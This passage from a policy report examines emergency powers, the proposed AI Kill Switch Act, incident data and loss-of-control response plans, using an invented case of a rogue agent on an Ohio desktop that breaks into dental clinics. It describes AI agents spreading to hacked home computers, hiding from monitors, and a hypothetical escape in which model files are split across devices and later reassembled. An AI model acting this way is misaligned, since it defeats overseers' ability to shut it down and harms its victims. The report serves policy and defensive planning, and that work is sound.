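If investigators found that agent on 40 hacked computers, they should start by examining two or three of them, with the owners' consent, to see what the copies have in common. If the copies shared a model key, the provider could use its records to identify others before closing the account. If the copies had only local models and no common channel, investigators would have nothing to sinkhole. They would have to identify the machines from victims' logs and ask internet providers to disconnect them or warn their owners. They would use a remote search warrant for any machines they could reach safely.

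## Emergency powers and response plans proposed for AI incidents

If an agent spreads to home computers that share no server or account, police depend on internet providers and the computers' owners to stop it. Since 2025, lawmakers and researchers have proposed emergency powers and plans for AI systems that escape human control. Most of these proposals assume that a company runs the system. The Ohio desktop is a hard case for them because a private person runs it and its main model is open-weight.

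### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give new powers to the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

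The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under it if the company operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue.

These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. They would also have 15 days to report any of these incidents:

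- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

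Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

After an incident, Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, but would first have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's files and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would then verify. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations.

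A company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order.

The bill isn't law. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

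### Whom the bill would reach in Ohio

The next table applies the bill to three parties in the invented case.

| Question | Operator in Ohio | Company that released the open-weight model | Provider of the fallback model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it offer the system to others through a hosted service? | No | Only if it also runs the model for customers | Yes |
| Did it earn $500 million from the system last year? | No | Possibly, if it is a large company | Probably, if it is one of the largest providers |
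| What could an order stop? | Nothing, because the bill doesn't cover the operator | The company's own service, but not the copy on the desktop | The agent's access to the fallback model |

The agent would therefore keep running on its local model. Lieu acknowledged this limit in an August interview, saying that the bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models because people can change them however they like after downloading them (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He left open the possibility of including such models in an alert system later.

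The bill places duties on large developers because they can carry out the orders on their own servers. A company that has published its model's files can't recall them, so fining it wouldn't stop an agent running on private hardware in Ohio.

CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It would have to update these definitions every year. It would also have to consider how companies make their models' files available, so it might extend the rules to more developers of open-weight models. But it couldn't cover anyone who runs or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

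The Ohio operator wanted the agent to earn money, so that exemption might not apply. Even if CISA covered the operator, a duty to have an off switch would add little, because the operator can already unplug the desktop. An enforceable order to switch the agent off would be more useful, because the operator would have to obey it even if they did not intend the break-ins. A civil court can sometimes already issue such an order.

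### How often somebody stops a harmful system

The case for new powers depends partly on whether people already manage to stop harmful AI systems. Perez examined this using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He started with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and used 80 to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified the other 1,400. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

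Nobody stopped the system in 972 of those incidents, or about 80%. In the other 241, the stop came from:

- a private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product (76)
- a government agency's order (58)
- a court order (41)
- a platform or cloud provider cutting the system off (34)
- a technical cut-off inside the system (32).

Perez also examined what was missing in the incidents where nobody stopped the system. In 340 incidents, someone could have stopped it with existing means. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the necessary technology or authority did not exist. The gap was legal or institutional in 506 of these and technical in 126.

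For agentic systems the balance was reversed, with technology missing in 30 incidents and authority in only five. But 15 of the 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents, which is too few to support a firm conclusion about agents on home computers.

The 80% figure also has limitations. The database contains harms that became public, so it may miss systems that someone quietly stopped before they did much damage. Perez didn't count it as a stop when a company withdrew a system after the harm was complete. The two models agreed in about 80% of the incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set in advance. He also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

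One of his rules was to classify deepfakes and other fabricated media spread through platforms as legal gaps, although no reliable technology exists to screen them out in advance. Classifying them as technical gaps would make the share of legal gaps much smaller.

### Stopping powers already in law

Perez then examined forty laws, standards and company policies that govern AI. He found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Three of these provide a way to stop a running system. The other four cover narrower actions, such as suspending a service or cancelling a licence.

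Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes closest to covering a private operator. It allows the head of any central government agency to require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. A person who runs an agent at home could plausibly be a "user". But agencies can use the power only to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, so it wouldn't cover payment demands to dental clinics. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because the law spreads it across the whole central government and creates no dedicated body to use it. The agency would also have to find someone able to carry out the order.

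Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets the authorities order them to do so. The EU AI Act requires people and organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it if it may present a risk, but exempts purely personal use. A general-purpose agent on a desktop may also not count as high-risk.

### Orders to hosting companies and internet providers

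Perez argues that emergency powers should also cover the companies whose equipment an agent uses. He identifies six places where somebody could interrupt an agent: the model, the program's connections to its tools, the server running the program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Existing AI laws don't cover the servers, the processors or the power supply.

His proposal would let the agency responsible for overseeing an AI system order these companies to interrupt a specified activity when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. The companies could include those that rent out computing power, host models or carry an agent's requests to its tools. Each order would have to:

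- identify the activity and limit disruption to other users
- give reasons
- expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary
- set the conditions for restarting and say who could confirm that they had been met.

Anyone affected could ask for a prompt review. Before releasing a system, the companies involved would also agree on a plan for stopping it.

This would help with an agent on a rented server in the United States, because the hosting company would have to act quickly even if nobody had charged the operator with a crime. It would help less with the German copy, because a US agency may have no authority over its host.

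In the Ohio house, the agent program, the model and the processor are all inside one desktop, so the only companies with outside control over it are the internet provider and the electricity company. Perez doesn't list home internet providers among his examples, but legislators could include them. An order to cut the internet connection could stop attacks on the clinics before officers reached the house. However, it would also disconnect the housemates, and the agent might switch to a mobile connection. Cutting the electricity would be harder to justify because somebody in the house might depend on medical equipment.

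The power could matter more if the agent had spread to 40 hacked home computers. Investigators would need several internet providers to act at the same time, and some might refuse a voluntary request. Perez cites Conficker, a worm that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but a participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

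Criminals could also fake compulsory orders. A criminal who persuaded a hosting company to obey a false emergency order could take a hospital's systems offline. Perez therefore wants companies to verify who sent an order and whether that person has the authority to give it. The agent should have no part in that check and no way to disable the mechanism that stops it.

### What the response plans would add

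Researchers have also written plans for responding to a loss of control, though they define the term differently. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define it as a situation in which people fail to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. They found that governments and AI companies had no shared way to recognise such an incident and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency.

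Somani and colleagues recommend emergency exercises, protected channels for employees to report dangers, and better information sharing, including about who has computing resources. They also say governments should consider making incident reports mandatory. They acknowledge that open-source models are harder to monitor because people can use and change them with little oversight. Tracking large purchases of computing power might reveal a new data centre, but it wouldn't identify the Ohio desktop among millions of similar computers.

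A more detailed plan by Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, covers only catastrophes in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes AI systems that deliberately resist control from accidents, such as several systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. It then matches the response to three classes of severity:

| Class | Restrictions the incident justifies | If the AI is resisting control | If the loss of control is accidental |
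| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Local measures, affecting at most one facility | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using another AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sealed-off environments, human approval of actions |
| 1 | Significant limits on data centres, networks or robots | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, international cooperation | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, limits on computing power |
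| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve them for an imminent loss of human control over the world. The Ohio case is far less severe than the kind of disaster the plan addresses. Judging by the table, taking the desktop offline would be a Class 0 measure, and police can already do it with a warrant.

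The plan is more relevant to an agent that has spread. Gruetzemacher warns that Class 1 measures require the authorities to control the equipment the AI needs, which may not be possible if it has moved to consumer devices. He also separates containing an AI from removing it, because a surviving copy could resume once the networks came back. In one scenario, an AI splits its model's files among many home devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news for signs that the emergency is ending, then reassembles the AI. This is speculation, and such an AI would probably be very slow, as Zhou and Freeman's test with TV boxes suggests. But even in a small case, it makes sense to look for surviving copies before restoring the network, so officers shouldn't reconnect the house's router until they have checked the other devices.

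The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a warning scale instead of a response procedure. It lists seven signs to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal, and gradual changes in a model's behaviour. The levels depend mainly on how common and serious these signs are:

- **Level 0:** nobody has observed any of them.
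- **Level 1:** they appear only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same sign.
- **Level 3:** several real incidents form a consistent pattern.
- **Level 4:** incidents are widespread, with measurable harm, deliberate concealment or three or more signs in one case.
- **Level 5:** controls have failed, corrections don't work and large-scale harm is hard to contain.

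The Ohio agent's use of stolen credentials might count as taking resources without permission. As an isolated incident, it would suggest Level 2, but the measurable harm to the clinics is a feature of Level 4. The scale could help governments track trends if police reported such cases consistently, but it wouldn't help an officer at the desktop decide what to do.

### Exercises and countermeasures for a global attack

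*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise about a much larger emergency, a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played senior US national security officials advising the president. They wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own, and some of those responses were incompatible. Many thought existing capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely.

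The participants prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, stronger critical infrastructure, and a detailed plan prepared in advance. Local police could help with the analysis. If they seized a desktop that held one of the attacking agents, the agent's transcripts might show who had instructed it, which could help the government avoid retaliating against the wrong country.

In another RAND study, from 2025, Michael Vermeer considered three ways to stop a rogue AI worldwide: using other AI tools against it, shutting down the internet, and setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which can disable electronics over a large area. Gruetzemacher describes two kinds of AI tool from that study, one that would hunt the rogue AI and another that would spread through computers and compete with it for resources. Both are hypothetical, and the first might need almost as much freedom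 as the AI it was hunting. Vermeer thought that shutting down the entire internet would be particularly difficult. These options would do far too much damage to justify using them against one desktop or even 40 infected home computers.

### Who must report an AI incident

Emergency powers are useful only if someone tells the authorities about the emergency. Several laws require AI companies to report serious incidents, but these duties wouldn't normally apply to the Ohio operator.

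| Law | Who must report | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | The state Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of models that pose systemic risks | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |
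| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Mainly providers, though organisations using the systems have some duties | National regulators | Postponed until at least December 2027 |

The California and New York laws cover incidents such as a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be a police force, including a local department. Perez points out that neither law specifies what the recipient should do or ensures that it has the expertise or power to intervene.

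The developer of an open-weight model could also have reporting duties, but it wouldn't know what the model was doing on someone's private hardware unless somebody told it. Downloading and running the model doesn't by itself make the operator a developer under these laws.

An older and broader Ohio law requires anyone who knows that a felony has been or is being committed to report it to the police. But if nobody intended the break-ins, there may be no felony to report. The constitutional protection against self-incrimination could also excuse an operator whose report would expose them to prosecution. The clinics have a clearer duty, because federal health privacy rules generally require them to tell patients about stolen records.

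Congress may change the state reporting rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on advanced AI, would have stopped states from adding reporting duties for developers. According to a summary that one of its sponsors published on November 19, the revised bill would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal standard. The revised text hadn't appeared by late November.

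### Who would take charge in the United States

No single agency has clear authority over every AI emergency. Perez notes that Executive Order 14409 gives AI security tasks to Homeland Security, the defence and treasury departments, the White House budget office and the National Cyber Director, but names no lead agency. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, it used the Commerce Department's export controls.

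For a major cyberattack, a 2016 presidential directive gives the FBI the lead in investigating the attackers and Homeland Security the lead in helping victims protect and restore their systems. The Kill Switch Act would put Homeland Security in charge of shutdown orders to large AI companies, but it wouldn't change who investigates criminal suspects.

Break-ins at three dental clinics probably wouldn't count as a major cyberattack. A local force could lead the Ohio investigation, or the FBI could take it because the victims are in two states and a copy is abroad. Local police would still be useful in an FBI case because they may receive the first complaint, know who lives in the house and be able to get there sooner than a federal team.

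In a national emergency involving home computers, federal agencies would probably need local police even more. CISA can send out a warning within minutes, but it doesn't have officers in every town to visit owners or secure machines. None of the plans described above gives patrol officers a procedure for doing so. A useful national plan would include a 24-hour phone number, brief instructions for isolating a computer, and a way to find out whether another police force had seized a copy of the same agent.

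### The case for new powers

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that the government shouldn't have to improvise. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors complain that officials had to use an awkward export law against Anthropic's models. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, adds that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, though those voters may disagree about when the government should use it.

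The argument is convincing for models that companies run themselves. Building and testing a way to stop such a model in advance is much safer than working one out during an emergency. A written procedure can also protect the company, because it sets out what officials must establish before giving an order.

The case for a new power over home operators is different because police already have search warrants and the operator's computer already has a power switch. But police may lack a quick way to make internet and hosting companies act when nobody appears to have committed a crime. Perez's proposal comes closer to providing one than the Kill Switch Act does.

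### Wrongful shutdowns and weak review

An emergency order can harm people uninvolved in the incident. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models under such an order. The government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities.

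The Kill Switch Act's definition of a loss of control could cover minor incidents. It sets no minimum amount of harm, so an agent that pursued an unintended goal might qualify even if the only harm was some lost email. Homeland Security's response would have to be proportionate, but the department would be the first to judge whether it was. CISA would have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing its rules, but the bill doesn't repeat that requirement for emergency orders.

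Perez gives an example of the harm a mistaken shutdown can cause. In July 2013, firefighters put out a fire on a parked locomotive near Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. They followed railway instructions and shut the locomotive down, but its engine had been supplying air to the brakes. As the air leaked, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and explosions killed 47 people. An official who shuts down an AI system without knowing what depends on it could make a similar mistake, for example if a hospital uses it to schedule urgent treatment.

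The bill's review process could leave a wrongful order in place for a long time. The department that issued the order would hear the first appeal, and it could reject the appeal by doing nothing for five days. The company could go to court, but the order might remain in force while the judges considered the case. The bill gives customers no right to appeal. Perez also notes that the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system. After grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, by contrast, US aviation regulators specified the work each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

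An expiry date and quick access to a judge would reduce these risks without preventing the government from acting in the first hour. Both would matter even more for an order against a private person, who is unlikely to have lawyers ready to challenge it over a weekend.

### Surveillance of home computing

To find dangerous agents on home computers before anyone complains, the government would need to know much more about what people do on their own machines. It could require websites to record who downloads open-weight models, make shops report sales of powerful graphics cards, or ask internet providers to look for traffic that resembles an agent's. All three would collect information about many people who use these models lawfully, including people who run them at home to keep their medical or financial questions private.

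The monitoring might also miss the people it was meant to find. Someone could copy a model from a friend's drive or use a computer they already owned. An internet provider can't see the data that a local model and the agent program exchange, because it never leaves the machine, and encryption hides the contents of much of the traffic that does leave.

Some researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their permission to run. Perez discusses this as a possible control on the specialised chips that run advanced AI. If governments extended it to home graphics cards, they could disable a machine without locating it. But they could also disable computers that people use for games, work and study, and a fault or a stolen signing key could shut down many of them at once.

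A power limited to machines that investigators have already linked to an attack would need far less surveillance. In Ohio, the clinics' logs led to one internet connection, so police didn't need a list of everyone who had downloaded the model. But with such a power, police would usually learn about an agent only after it had harmed somebody.
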